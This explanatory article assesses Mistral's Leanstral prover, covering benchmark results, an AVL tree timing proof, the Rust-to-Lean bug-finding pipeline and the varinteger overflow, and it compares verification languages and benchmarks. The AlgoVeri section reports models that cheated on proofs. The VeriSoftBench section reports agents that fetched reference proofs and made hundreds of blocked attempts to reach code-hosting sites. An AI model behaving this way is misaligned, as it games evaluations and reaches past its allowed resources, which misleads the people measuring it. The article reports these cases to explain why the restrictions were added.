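Mistral's 87% on PutnamBench and the outside researchers' 38% on the *Formal Conjectures* set are compatible. Much of the gap could be due to how much work the model was allowed to do. In Mistral's own results, the score drops to 36.3% when each of eight attempts is limited to 200,000 tokens, and a single attempt would score lower. The outside researchers also chose different kinds of problems, including statements built on definitions that Mathlib doesn't contain.

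The *Formal Conjectures* results cast doubt on whether Leanstral is one of the strongest provers available. In its announcement, Mistral compared Leanstral on PutnamBench and FATE with specialised systems and with AxProverBase, a scaffold for general models, but not with a current general model working in its own coding tool. *Formal Conjectures* made that comparison, and every general model with tools beat Leanstral by more than 20 points.

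A price of $4 per problem also isn't especially cheap by the standards of late 2026. On ProofBench, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 99% of the problems at an average cost of $0.23, and the three Claude models with perfect scores cost between $0.56 and $2.70. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 60% for $0.12. Those problems may be easier to prove than Putnam problems, so the prices aren't directly comparable. Still, Mistral advertised large savings relative to Seed-Prover and Aleph, and by October customers who didn't need to run the model privately had much cheaper alternatives to both.

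## Has it proved properties or found bugs in real software?

Mistral AI has published two examples of Leanstral 1.5 working on software. In one, it proved a limit on how long operations on a search tree can take. In the other, it searched 57 Rust repositories and found 11 bugs. Mistral had trained the model mainly for mathematics, so both examples test whether that skill carries over to code.

### A time limit for a self-balancing tree

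A binary search tree stores keys so that everything to the left of a key is smaller and everything to the right is larger. A search starts at the top and goes left or right at each level, so the time it takes depends on the tree's height. If someone inserts 1, 2, 3 and so on in order, a plain search tree becomes a chain, and a search may have to visit every key.

An AVL tree prevents this by keeping the heights of the two subtrees below every key within 1 of each other. When an insertion or deletion breaks this rule, the program rearranges a few keys in a step called a rotation. For example, after 1, 2 and 3 are inserted, a rotation moves 2 to the top and puts 1 and 3 below it.

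Leanstral proved that insertion and deletion take O(log n) steps in a tree with n keys, so the number of steps grows no faster than the logarithm of n. Textbooks have long included this result for the algorithm. Leanstral proved it for one implementation, which Mistral AI calls real but doesn't name.

An ordinary Lean function returns only its result, so a theorem about the function can't refer to the time it took. The tree's code therefore uses a monad called TimeM. A monad is a way to chain computations that carry something extra along with their results, which in this case is a count of steps. A simplified version fits in a few lines:

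```lean
structure Timed (α : Type) where
  value : α
  steps : Nat

def tick {α : Type} (a : α) : Timed α := ⟨a, 1⟩

def andThen {α β : Type} (m : Timed α) (f : α → Timed β) : Timed β :=
  ⟨(f m.value).value, m.steps + (f m.value).steps⟩
```

`tick` returns a value at a cost of one step. `andThen` passes the value of one computation to the next and adds up their steps. A search can then count its own comparisons:

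```lean
inductive Tree where
  | leaf
  | node (left : Tree) (key : Nat) (right : Tree)

def find (x : Nat) : Tree → Timed Bool
  | .leaf => tick false
  | .node l k r =>
    andThen (tick (compare x k)) fun
      | .lt => find x l
      | .eq => tick true
      | .gt => find x r
```

In a tree with 4 at the top and 2 and 6 below it, looking for 5 takes three steps. The program compares 5 with 4, then with 6, and then finds nothing below 6. Each level adds at most one comparison, so a search in a tree of height $h$ takes at most $h + 1$ steps.

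Insertion is harder to analyse because the code also checks the balance and may rotate the tree. The next operation depends on the value the last one returned, so a proof about the count has to follow the program's logic too. Mistral says Leanstral unfolded TimeM layer by layer, used induction on the tree and covered every path through the rebalancing code.

### From 48 steps per level to a logarithm

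For insertion, Leanstral's limit was 48 steps per level of height plus a constant. Mistral doesn't itemise the 48, but a limit of this form usually comes from comparing each level with the one below. Let $T(h)$ be the most steps an insertion can take in a tree of height $h$. The program compares keys, inserts into a subtree of height at most $h - 1$, and then rebalances. If everything except the inner insertion costs at most 48 steps, then

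$$T(h) \le T(h-1) + 48$$

and therefore $T(h) \le 48h + c$, where $c$ is the cost of inserting into an empty tree.

Mistral calls the limit almost tight. An argument like this can overcount by allowing for a rotation at every level, since an AVL insertion needs at most one single or double rotation.

The remaining step is to relate height to the number of keys. In the standard argument, $N(h)$ is the smallest number of keys an AVL tree of height $h$ can have. Such a tree has one key at the top, a subtree of height $h - 1$ and, because the heights may differ by 1, another of height $h - 2$:

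$$N(h) = 1 + N(h-1) + N(h-2)$$

The first two values are $N(0) = 0$ and $N(1) = 1$, and the next are 2, 4, 7 and 12. The minimum at least doubles with every two levels, so $h \le 2\log_2(n+1)$. An insertion therefore takes at most $96\log_2(n+1) + c$ steps.

The exact values of $N(h)$ give a tighter upper limit. An AVL tree with a million keys has at most 28 levels, so an insertion takes at most 1,344 steps plus the constant. With 2 million keys, the tree can have one more level, which raises the limit by 48 steps.

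The theorem covers only the number of steps. An insertion function that returned the tree unchanged would also satisfy it, so anyone relying on the code would need separate proofs that insertion adds the key and keeps the tree in order. Steps are whatever the programmer chose to count, rather than seconds, and the proof doesn't cover work that the code leaves uncounted.

This is still a much more substantial result than the March theorem about `plus2`. The proof took more than 2.7 million tokens, and Mistral doesn't report whether it attempted other proofs of this size and failed.

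### Translating Rust into Lean

To look for bugs, Mistral built an automatic pipeline around Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust programs into Lean. Ho and Protzenko introduced Aeneas in 2022, and other groups use it too.

In many languages, two parts of a program can refer to the same piece of memory, and one can change it while the other is using it. A translation of such a program into Lean would have to keep track of the whole memory, because Lean functions can't change values in place. Rust's ownership rules make this unnecessary, because while one part of a program can change a value through a reference, no other part can touch it. As *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) explains, Aeneas can therefore turn a function that changes a value into one that takes the old value and returns the new one.

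The translation has three stages, which *AutoSpec* (2026) describes. The Rust compiler converts the source code into its own simpler internal form. A tool called Charon rewrites that form to show which references have borrowed each value and when they give it back. Aeneas then produces Lean definitions. For example, this Rust function adds 1 to a number in place:

```rust
fn bump(x: &mut u64) {
    *x = *x + 1;
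}
```

In Lean, it becomes roughly this:

```lean
def bump (x : U64) : Result U64 := x + 1#u64
```

The type `u64` holds whole numbers from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1, so adding 1 to the largest one causes an overflow. To account for this, every arithmetic operation in the Lean version returns a `Result`, which is either a number or a failure. A theorem can then state that a function never fails.

Aeneas handles only the safe part of Rust, and it doesn't support floating-point numbers, the usual way for programs to store decimals. Mistral doesn't explain how it chose the 57 repositories or how much of each one Aeneas could translate. According to *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), Aeneas keeps specifications and proofs separate from the Rust source, so nobody has to add anything to the original program. This is a practical advantage when scanning other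 people's code.

### Four attempts to prove, four to refute

After the translation, Leanstral writes properties based on its guess at what the code's author intended. It gets four attempts to prove each property. If all four fail, it gets four attempts to prove the negation.

Only a proof of the negation shows that a property is false. If Leanstral can prove neither, the question stays open.

Starting with proofs saves work when most properties are true, since Leanstral may need only one attempt. If a property is false, Leanstral wastes four proof attempts before trying to refute it. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) contrasts this with DeepSeek-Prover, which attempts proofs and disproofs in parallel.

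Mistral reports these results:

| Result | Number | Share of flags |
|---|---|---|
| Violated properties flagged | 47 | 100% |
| Not genuine bugs | 36 | 77% |
| Genuine bugs | 11 | 23% |
| Genuine and not yet reported on GitHub | 5 | 11% |

A reviewer would have to check about four flags for each genuine bug and nine for each new one. Mistral doesn't say how many properties there were in total, or how many Leanstral proved or left open, so readers can't estimate how many bugs the pipeline missed. Mistral also didn't run an ordinary testing tool on the same repositories for comparison.

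### Why were most of the flags wrong?

The disproofs were almost certainly valid, because Lean checks them. For the 36 other flags, either the property or the Lean version of the code must have failed to match what mattered in the real program. Mistral doesn't explain what went wrong.

A property that Leanstral refutes may not be one the code's author intended. Suppose a function computes an average by dividing a total by a count. Leanstral might propose that the function returns an answer for all inputs, then refute this by setting the count to 0. This is a bug if another part of the program can pass in 0. If every caller rules out a count of 0 first, the function is fine and the property was too strong.

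Tools that look for bugs without running the code often have this problem. Trail of Bits' *Detect Go’s silent arithmetic bugs with go-panikint* (2025) discusses it for overflows in Go programs. Such tools flag many lines that an attacker can't reach, or where checks elsewhere in the code make the overflow harmless. A correct proof about one function in isolation can mislead in the same way.

Some flags may also come from differences between the Rust code and its translation. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* looked for such differences by running both versions on the same inputs. Mistral doesn't mention such a test in its announcement.

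A disproof usually contains a specific input for which the property fails, so a script could run the original Rust function on that input and discard any failure that doesn't also occur in Rust. People would still have to decide whether the input matters. Four flags per bug is tolerable if each takes a minute to judge, but much worse if a maintainer has to learn Lean to understand them.

### A bug at the largest number

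Mistral describes only one of the 11 bugs. It is in varinteger, a Rust library that stores whole numbers in a variable number of bytes so that small numbers take up less space. Lib.rs' *varinteger* page lists 94 lines of code, a last release in July 2018, and 13 other Rust packages that use the library directly or indirectly.

This kind of storage is designed for numbers that aren't negative. To store negative numbers as well, programs often use zigzag encoding, which alternates between the two signs. It encodes 0 as 0, −1 as 1, 1 as 2, −2 as 3 and 2 as 4. The decoder halves an even number. For an odd number, it can add 1, halve the result and make it negative.

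According to Mistral, varinteger's function for this step, `sign`, contains the expression `value + 1`. A decoder built around that expression could look like this:

```rust
fn sign(value: u64) -> i64 {
    if value % 2 == 0 {
        (value / 2) as i64
    } else {
        -(((value + 1) / 2) as i64)
    }
}
```

It works for every input except one:

| Encoded value | `value + 1` | Decoded number |
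|---|---|---|
| 4 | Not needed | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | −2 |
| 2⁶⁴ − 3 | 2⁶⁴ − 2 | −(2⁶³ − 1) |
| 2⁶⁴ − 1 | 2⁶⁴, too large for `u64` | Should be −2⁶³ |

The last input is 18,446,744,073,709,551,615, the largest `u64`. It is the valid code for the smallest signed 64-bit number, according to Servo's *Struct VarintEncoding* page, which documents the same zigzag rule in another library.

In debug mode, which programmers use during development, Rust stops the program when a calculation overflows. In release mode, the usual setting for finished software, it doesn't check for overflow by default, and the sum wraps around to 0. Half of 0 is 0, so the decoder returns 0 instead of −9,223,372,036,854,775,808 and gives no warning.

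In the pipeline, trying to prove a property such as "`sign` never fails" would expose this bug. Leanstral can't prove the property because it is false. To prove the negation, it only has to supply the largest `u64` and let Lean calculate that the addition fails.

A decoder can easily avoid the bug by halving an odd number first, rounding down, then negating the result and subtracting 1. For the largest input, this gives −(2⁶³ − 1) − 1, which is correct. The formula on Docs.rs' *Crate zigzag* page, which documents a separate Rust library, uses bitwise operations and has no `value + 1` to overflow.

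The input could come from outside the program. The docs.rs page *Crate varinteger* lists a public function, `signed_decode`, that reads a signed number from a series of bytes. In the usual format for such numbers, the largest `u64` takes ten bytes, which a damaged or malicious file could easily contain.

### Would testing have found it?

Mistral AI calls the bug an edge case "that testing and fuzzing would typically miss". Fuzzing runs a program on many automatically generated inputs. Programmers who read the announcement objected that both methods routinely include the largest and smallest values.

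One of them wrote a simple property-based test, in which the programmer states a general rule and a tool generates inputs that might break it. The rule was that encoding and then decoding a signed number should return the original. The test failed dozens of times in less than a second.

This programmer posted a failure in which a multiplication overflowed on the number 4,611,686,018,427,387,904, or 2⁶². Doubling 2⁶² gives 2⁶³, one more than the largest signed 64-bit number. This can't be the overflow in `value + 1`, and it probably happens during encoding. It also affects far more inputs, since half of the positive numbers this type can hold are at least 2⁶², while Mistral's bug affects only one.

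The test therefore doesn't prove that a fuzzer would have found the same bug, but it still weakens Mistral's example. If the library fails on so many large numbers, the bug most likely survived because nobody had tested it with large numbers. Another reader asked a general AI model to look for bugs in the source code without consulting the project's GitHub issues, and it also reported the `value + 1` bug.

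Testing with completely random inputs would almost never reveal that bug, since only one input in about 18 quintillion triggers it. But testers can also pick specific values. For example, another Rust library's ordinary test of encoding and decoding includes the largest and smallest signed 64-bit numbers, as its source code on Docs.rs shows.

There is also some doubt about who found the bug first. Someone reported the same bug on varinteger's GitHub page about a week before Mistral's announcement. This may have been a Mistral employee reporting the result before publication, which would be normal practice. The Decoder counts the varinteger bug among the five new ones, but Mistral's wording doesn't make clear whether it is one of those five or only one of the 11.

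The best reply to the critics is that a proof is mainly meant to show that code is correct for every input, not to find bugs. If Leanstral proved that a corrected `sign` always returns the right answer, the proof would cover all 2⁶⁴ possible `u64` inputs. Testing them one by one, at a billion a second, would take more than 580 years. A proof also covers ordinary-looking inputs that produce an extreme value partway through a calculation, which are much harder for test generators to find than extreme inputs.

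However, Mistral's results provide little evidence about this advantage because the company reports only the properties that failed. A list of useful properties that Leanstral had proved about the 57 repositories would have been better evidence than one overflow in a neglected library.

### Use outside Mistral

No one outside Mistral appears to have published a case of using Leanstral to verify real software or find bugs in it. Other researchers do use the model, but for mathematics. *Magenta* (2026), for example, uses it to translate another model's solutions into Lean, and instructs it not to repair the mathematics, so that a better proof doesn't hide an error in the original solution.

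Aeneas has a stronger record. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Joachim Breitner, of the non-profit that develops Lean, used it to prove that con-ron, a proof checker written in Rust, follows the same checking algorithm as con-leche, a checker written in Lean. Con-ron, which AI translated from con-leche, now comes with Lean, and users can run it to recheck their proofs.

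Anthropic's Claude wrote con-leche and proved it consistent under Breitner's close supervision. De Moura doesn't name the AI that translated con-leche into Rust, and he doesn't mention Leanstral. Unlike the 57 repositories, con-ron also had an existing program that defined what the Rust code should do, so the prover didn't have to guess.

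## How else can AI-written code be verified?

Lean is one of several languages for proving programs correct. In two of the others, Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver does much of the proving. When researchers tested AI models in all three languages in 2025, the models did best in Dafny and worst in Lean. Agents have since solved nearly every task in several Lean benchmarks, but nobody seems to have published a result for Leanstral on any of them.

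### One loop in Dafny and in Lean

Suppose a program adds up the numbers from `n` down to 1 in a loop, and its result must match the slow sum from the earlier example. In Dafny, the whole file could look like this:

```dafny
function SlowSum(n: nat): nat {
  if n == 0 then 0 else n + SlowSum(n - 1)
}

method LoopSum(n: nat) returns (total: nat)
  ensures total == SlowSum(n)
{
  total := 0;
  var k: nat := n;
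  while k > 0
    invariant total + SlowSum(k) == SlowSum(n)
  {
    total := total + k;
    k := k - 1;
  }
}
```

The person writes the specification, which consists of the line that names the method, the `ensures` line, and `SlowSum`. The AI writes the rest, including the `invariant`, a statement that must be true before and after every pass through the loop. Here, the invariant is that the total so far plus the numbers still to come equals the answer.

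Dafny turns the file into logical formulas and sends them to a solver, normally de Moura's Z3. The solver has to show that the invariant is true at the start, that each pass keeps it true, and that it guarantees the right answer when `k` reaches 0. It also has to show that the loop ends, and nobody writes out any of these proofs.

In Lean, with `slowSum` defined as before, the same program needs more text:

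```lean
def addUp (total : Nat) : Nat → Nat
  | 0 => total
  | k + 1 => addUp (total + (k + 1)) k

def loopSum (n : Nat) : Nat := addUp 0 n

theorem addUp_eq (total k : Nat) : addUp total k = total + slowSum k := by
  induction k generalizing total with
  | zero => simp [addUp, slowSum]
  | succ k ih =>
    rw [addUp, ih, slowSum]
    omega

theorem loopSum_correct (n : Nat) : loopSum n = slowSum n := by
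  rw [loopSum, addUp_eq, Nat.zero_add]
```

The person writes `slowSum` and the statement of `loopSum_correct`, and the AI writes everything else. The lemma `addUp_eq` expresses the same idea as the Dafny invariant, but the AI also has to write the induction that proves it. Lean's kernel then checks the proof.

When Dafny's solver fails, Dafny reports the condition it couldn't prove but doesn't show the remaining goals as Lean does, so the AI has to guess which hint is missing. The result also depends on the correctness of the solver and the program that translates the code into formulas, both of which are much larger than Lean's kernel.

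Verus works like Dafny but adds specifications to Rust code, where numbers have a maximum size. With `u64`, the total overflows once `n` passes about 6.07 billion, so Verus would reject this loop until someone put a limit on `n`. The Dafny and Lean versions use number types that have no maximum.

### Verified software in other languages

Most of the best-known verified software predates AI provers. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, an MIT master's thesis, gives these examples:

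| Language | Who or what finds the proof | Verified software |
|---|---|---|
| Rocq | Mostly the author | CompCert, a C compiler |
| Isabelle | Mostly the author | seL4, the core of an operating system |
| F* | Mostly a solver | HACL*, cryptographic code that the library libcrux reuses |
| Dafny | Mostly a solver | IronFleet (distributed systems) and VeriBetrKV (storage), both research projects |
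| Verus | Mostly a solver | dalek-lite, for a library of elliptic-curve cryptography |

Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) report in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* that CompCert and seL4 each took many person-years. AI has made some of this work much faster. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), coding agents working in parallel ported CompCert to Lean in six weeks. On 29 small programs, the port's compiled code ran as fast as CompCert's, though compiling took about twice as long. The port was easier than designing and verifying a new compiler because the agents had a finished one to follow.

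### Five benchmarks for verified code

*VERINA* (2025) contains 189 short, standalone problems in Lean. It can test a model on writing the specification, the program or the proof. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a stricter test with 161 problems. The model reads a description in English, writes a formal specification and has to prove it equivalent to a hidden reference specification. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference specification.

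*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) defines "vericoding" as writing a program and its proof from a formal specification, in contrast to vibe-coding. Its benchmark has 12,504 specifications: 7,141 in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has only 77 tasks, but each has equivalent specifications in all three languages. The tasks are textbook algorithms, such as inserting a key into a self-balancing tree, where the proof has to cover the whole data structure and not just one step.

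*VeriSoftBench* (2026) is the benchmark closest to the work Mistral built Leanstral for. The model writes only the proofs, completing 500 unfinished ones from real Lean repositories that rely on each project's own definitions and lemmas across many files.

Scores on all five have risen quickly. Two of the newest results come from *EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which presents a public proving service built around DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general open-weight model. The CLEVER result comes from *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026).

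| Benchmark, in Lean | Early result | Later result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 15.3%, Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.5%, EUREKA |
| CLEVER, all stages | 0.6%, best of several methods | 36.6%, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Vericoding, 423 selected tasks | 22.5%, GPT-5 | 95.0%, GPT-5.4 |
| AlgoVeri | 23.4%, GPT-5.3 Codex | 100%, EUREKA |
| VeriSoftBench, 100 selected tasks | 65%, Gemini 3 Pro | 100%, several agents |

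The progress on VERINA is smaller than it looks in the table, because Claude Opus 4.1 had to write both the program and the proof, while EUREKA was given the program. EUREKA proved all but one of the VERINA tasks, and it proved that the remaining one was false as stated because it lacked a necessary assumption.

The AlgoVeri scores count every proof that Lean accepts. When Zhao and colleagues also had a language model judge whether each program used the requested algorithm, GPT-5.3 Codex's score in Lean fell from 23.4% to 11.7%. Some models had cheated, and others had proved a simpler algorithm that met the same specification. Ganguly and colleagues don't report such a check, so some of their 77 programs might fail it.

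### Why did Lean start so far behind?

The first comparisons between languages gave these results:

| Test | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding, solved by at least one of nine models | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| AlgoVeri, Gemini 3 Flash | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| AlgoVeri, GPT-5.3 Codex | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

Much of Dafny's lead comes from its solver, since a model that has found the right invariant has often finished. In Lean, the model still has to find the proof steps, and Zhao and colleagues observed models inventing tactics and lemmas that don't exist. In Verus, models often failed to write code the tool could even read. Bursuc and colleagues point out that Verus is newer and has fewer examples to learn from, and they suspect that models learned Lean mainly from mathematics.

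The vericoding figures also compare different sets of tasks. AlgoVeri avoids this by specifying the same tasks in three languages, but a specification worded the same way in each can be awkward to use in Lean. GPT-5.3 Codex did equally well in Verus and Lean, so Lean isn't always the hardest of the three.

The test conditions mattered at least as much as the language. For most tasks, Bursuc and colleagues gave models only five attempts and showed them Lean's errors after each one. Yao repeated this method on 423 of the Lean tasks with GPT-5.4, which solved 24.6%. Yao then turned on the model's reasoning, kept its earlier attempts in one continuing conversation and let it search Mathlib. The same model solved 60.3% within ten calls and 95.0% within 50. Yao didn't rerun the Dafny or Verus tasks, so it isn't clear how much of the gap between languages would remain under the new conditions.

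### Half of CLEVER's reference specifications were wrong

The CLEVER score of 36.6% is lower than the others because the benchmark was faulty. Sosso and colleagues ran three agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the open model Kimi K2.5 on it, and found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all the findings.

The most common error, found in 21 problems, was a specification based on a misreading of the English description. The most common mistake in the Lean code itself, found in 15 problems, was "and" where the specification needed "if … then". For example, the intended rule might be that if a list isn't empty, the result is its largest element. An empty list can never satisfy a specification that requires the list to be non-empty *and* the result to be its largest element. In two other problems, a correct solution depended on an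 open mathematical conjecture, which in one case was the Collatz conjecture.

CLEVER can reject a good specification even when its reference specification is sound. An English description may not say what should happen with an empty list, so two careful people could write different specifications, and CLEVER accepts only the reading its reference uses. It can also accept a specification that no program could meet if the reference is impossible to meet too, because two such specifications count as equivalent. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind.

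When the researchers counted every defensible specification and left out four impossible tasks, Claude completed 151 of the remaining 157, or 96.2%. The agents themselves judged which specifications were defensible, though the researchers inspected Claude's work by hand. Claude also had an hour for each stage, while the original test allowed ten minutes.

### One long attempt or many branches?

Yao also tried to improve on the plain agent with tree search, which keeps several approaches open. A plain agent that starts with a poor strategy may keep extending it, because its whole conversation is about that strategy. In Yao's tree search, a parent agent gives subagents different advice, reads their reports, and decides whether to continue one of them or start another.

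The first design carried only the unfinished proof from one round to the next, so new subagents had to repeat the library searches of earlier ones. In the first round, subagents made 11.5 searches per submitted proof, compared with 5.3 for the plain agent. This design solved 67.8% of the tasks with GPT-5.4. The final design let a new subagent branch off from an earlier subagent's whole conversation, including its search results, and solved 88.2%.

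The plain agent still did better, with 95.0% for the same number of calls. On the hardest tasks, 62 problems about arithmetic on very large numbers, tree search was slightly ahead after 20 calls, but by 50 calls it had solved 72.6% and the plain agent 87.1%. The plain agent made most of its progress late, solving 20 problems in its first 20 calls and 22 more in the next ten. Yao attributes this to such proofs needing long, uninterrupted work on one approach. That supports the simple loop Leanstral uses, at least for programs this small.

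### Keeping agents away from the answers

On VeriSoftBench, general coding agents already solve almost all of the 100 selected tasks without special help. Lwin tested whether FORALL-LEAN-AGENT, which has a second AI session review each proof, could improve on them. The system gives the agent a copy of the repository with the existing proofs removed. Its search tools return theorem statements but no proofs, and it blocks internet traffic except to the model's provider. If the agent stops before the proof passes, the system restarts it with the latest errors.

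These restrictions were added because agents in earlier runs had found the reference proofs in other copies of the repository or downloaded them, and some of their answers were nearly identical to the originals. In a later test, Numina's agent tried to contact code-hosting sites in 26 of 86 audited tasks. The system blocked all 425 requests, so nobody knows whether they would have led to the answers.

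With GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort, OpenAI's Codex solved 93 tasks alone and 100 with Lwin's system, and the cost fell from $69 to $62. With Claude Fable 5, Claude Code solved 96 tasks alone and 100 with the system, but the cost rose from $157 to $350. These are single runs with different limits on attempts and compilation, so the improvement may not come from the system's design. The 100 tasks are also now too easy to distinguish the best agents, and Lwin didn't test the other 400.

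### Aleph on cryptographic Rust

These benchmarks start from code or specifications already in Lean. According to *AutoSpec*, earlier benchmarks didn't systematically test agents on ordinary programs that a tool has translated into Lean. Klaus and colleagues tried this on a small scale with Plonky3, a Rust toolkit for cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly. They translated functions into Lean with Aeneas or the similar tool Hax, wrote specifications, and used the provers Aleph and Aristotle for some of the proofs.

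One function decides how far to shrink the data in one round of a protocol by taking the smallest of up to three limits. The researchers stated six theorems about it, and in February 2026 Aleph proved two: that the result never exceeds the fixed maximum, and that it never goes past the final target. Aleph also identified an unnecessary assumption in the first theorem. The other four theorems still had `sorry` in place of a proof when the paper came out in May.

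The provers were good at following branches and at simple arithmetic. People still had to find loop invariants, connect the code to the underlying algebra, and decide what to assume about outside code. Two theorems are too few to say much about AI provers in general. EUREKA's results on AlgoVeri also suggest that agents had become much better at such work by November.

The translation tools couldn't handle one of Plonky3's functions because it was written to work with many types of number, so the researchers rewrote it for a single type. The proof covers the rewritten version, and people have to judge whether it matches the code in use.

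### Is there a Leanstral score?

Leanstral appears to have no published score on VERINA, CLEVER, the vericoding benchmark, AlgoVeri or VeriSoftBench. Mistral reported results only on FLTEval and mathematics benchmarks. Ganguly and colleagues include Leanstral 1.5 in their PutnamBench comparison but not in their program verification table, and Lwin doesn't list it for VeriSoftBench.

This gap is awkward for a model that Mistral promoted as a way to prove code correct. VeriSoftBench would be a natural test, since Leanstral is supposed to work well in repositories. A company that wants an open-weight model for verified code can already find results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in EUREKA. Without special training for Lean, that model solved 670 PutnamBench problems at $0.17 each, while Leanstral solved 587 at about $4 each.

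### When is a cheaper check enough?

Two possible bugs in a Rust version of the loop show how the methods differ. In the first, the AI writes `while k > 1`, so the loop never adds the last number. In the second, the loop is right but the total is too large for `u64`.

| Check | Loop stops too early | Total is too large |
|---|---|---|
| Types | Miss it | Miss it |
| Property-based test | Finds it almost at once | Finds it only with `n` above 6.07 billion |
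| Fuzzing for crashes | Misses it, since nothing crashes | Finds it only with such an `n`, in debug mode |
| Review by a second model | Probably finds it | May find it |
| Proof in Verus | Fails, which exposes it | Fails until someone limits `n` |

Types take almost no effort to use, and Rust's types also prevent many memory errors, so they are worth using everywhere. They are rarely enough on their own, because a wrong number has the same type as a right one.

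A property-based test could compare the loop's result with `n * (n + 1) / 2`. It takes minutes to write and usually seconds to run. Such a test is enough for most ordinary code, where a rare failure is tolerable. But as Klaus and colleagues point out, it depends on someone anticipating the right kind of input. Here, a tester might avoid huge values of `n` because each would take billions of steps.

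Fuzzing tests inputs nobody thought of and takes mostly machine time rather than human effort. It suits programs that read files from untrusted sources, where crashes and hangs are the main worry. It won't detect a wrong answer from a program that otherwise runs normally unless it has a rule to check the output against.

A second model can review the intention behind the code as well as the code itself, so it is useful for checking specifications. In CLEVER, agents found 80 defective specifications, while an earlier project's property-based tests had flagged 18. GPT-5.4 and Kimi together flagged 77 of the 81 problems where Claude had found a faulty specification or helper function, though GPT-5.4 also raised eight false alarms. This kind of review requires model fees and some human time, and for low-risk changes it may be enough alongside tests. But it gives no guarantee, and models trained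 on similar data may miss the same errors.

A proof covers every input, and finding one has become cheap for small programs. EUREKA cost an average of 6 cents per VERINA task and 9 cents per AlgoVeri task, including failed attempts, and typically took 19 and 49 minutes respectively. In a real project, most of the expense comes from writing the specification, translating the code and repairing proofs when the code changes. This expense is worthwhile for cryptography, storage systems and other software where one rare input can do great damage, especially if an attacker can choose it.

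Even then, testing first makes sense, because a quick test can expose a false property before an agent spends time trying to prove it.

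## What can still be wrong with code that has been proved correct?

A valid proof shows that a program meets its specification, but a specification can allow programs that nobody would want. The theorem in Mistral AI's launch post about `plus2`, a program in a small teaching language, has this weakness. With the post's special notation written out, the program and its theorem are:

```lean
def plus2 : com := .CAss "X" (.APlus (.AId "X") (.ANum 2))

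theorem plus2_spec (st : state) (n : Nat) (st' : state)
    (h1 : st "X" = n) (h2 : ceval plus2 st st') :
    st' "X" = n + 2
```

A `state` gives the value of every variable, and `ceval plus2 st st'` means that running `plus2` from state `st` ends in state `st'`. In words, if `X` is `n` before the run and the run ends, `X` is `n + 2` afterwards.

### Two bad programs that pass

Two other programs satisfy the same theorem when they take the place of `plus2`:

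```lean
def wipesY : com := .CSeq plus2 (.CAss "Y" (.ANum 0))

def spins : com := .CWhile .BTrue .CSkip
```

`wipesY` adds 2 to `X` and then sets `Y` to 0, erasing its previous value. The theorem still holds because it is only about `X`.

`spins` runs an empty loop forever without adding anything. The rules for `ceval` give a `while` loop an end state only if its condition eventually becomes false. The condition here is always true, so no state `st'` can satisfy `h2`. A claim of the form "if the run ends, then …" is automatically true of a run that never ends, and logicians call such a claim vacuously true.

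A better specification describes the whole end state:

```lean
def AddsTwo (c : com) : Prop :=
  ∀ st : state, ceval c st (update st "X" (st "X" + 2))
```

Here `update` changes `X` and leaves every other variable unchanged. `spins` fails because it has no end state. `wipesY` fails if `Y` starts at 5, for example, because it ends with `Y` at 0 and the specification requires 5. `plus2` passes, and its proof uses the language's rule for assignments once. The stronger specification is also shorter than Mistral's theorem, so weak specifications don't always come from trying to save space.

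Even `AddsTwo` doesn't limit how many steps a program takes. A program that added 1 to `X` a million times and then subtracted 999,998 would satisfy it. The numbers in this language also have no maximum, so the proof doesn't rule out an overflow if someone rewrites the program for a real machine.

### Where the gaps are

In each case below, the proof is valid. Kernel bugs and hidden axioms are a separate problem because they let an invalid proof through.

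| Gap | Example |
|---|---|
| The statement is wrong | The theorem requires `X` to end at `n + 3` |
| The statement is incomplete | The program may wipe `Y` |
| The statement is vacuous | The program never ends |
| Part of the program has no specification | A library's file reader has no theorems |
| Something beneath the proof fails | The compiler, or another program the code relies on, has a bug |

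De Moura argues that writing a proof exposes wrong assumptions because the prover gets stuck on them. This works when a statement requires too much, like the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem in the Xena post. But a statement that requires too little is easier to prove than the right one, so the prover doesn't get stuck and nobody gets a warning.

### How often are formal statements wrong?

The most detailed count comes from mathematics. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures*, a public collection of problems stated in Lean, have fixed 291 statements that didn't match what their authors meant. In 140 of them (48%), the person or AI translating the problem had misrepresented the source, for instance by leaving out a condition. Another 103 (35%) were wrong because the translator misunderstood how Lean or Mathlib represents something. In 39, the source itself contained a mistake or left out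 something that experts take for granted.

One semantic error was in a definition of polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. The Lean version required the coefficient of every power of the variable to be odd. In Mathlib, powers above a polynomial's degree have coefficient 0, which is even, so no polynomial could meet the definition. Any theorem beginning "for every polynomial with odd coefficients" would have been vacuously true. The corrected definition requires odd coefficients only for powers up to the degree.

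The 291 corrections don't give an error rate, since nobody knows how many mistakes remain among the collection's 7,559 statements. The audit of 100 statements mentioned earlier is a better guide. Besides the four impossible statements, it found seven that had changed into problems at least as hard as the intended ones, and three weaker than intended, which a prover could solve without proving the original claims.

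Experts in both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution to this collection, and most problems have a written source to compare with. Few software projects have either, so their specifications may well be worse.

### Can AI write the specification?

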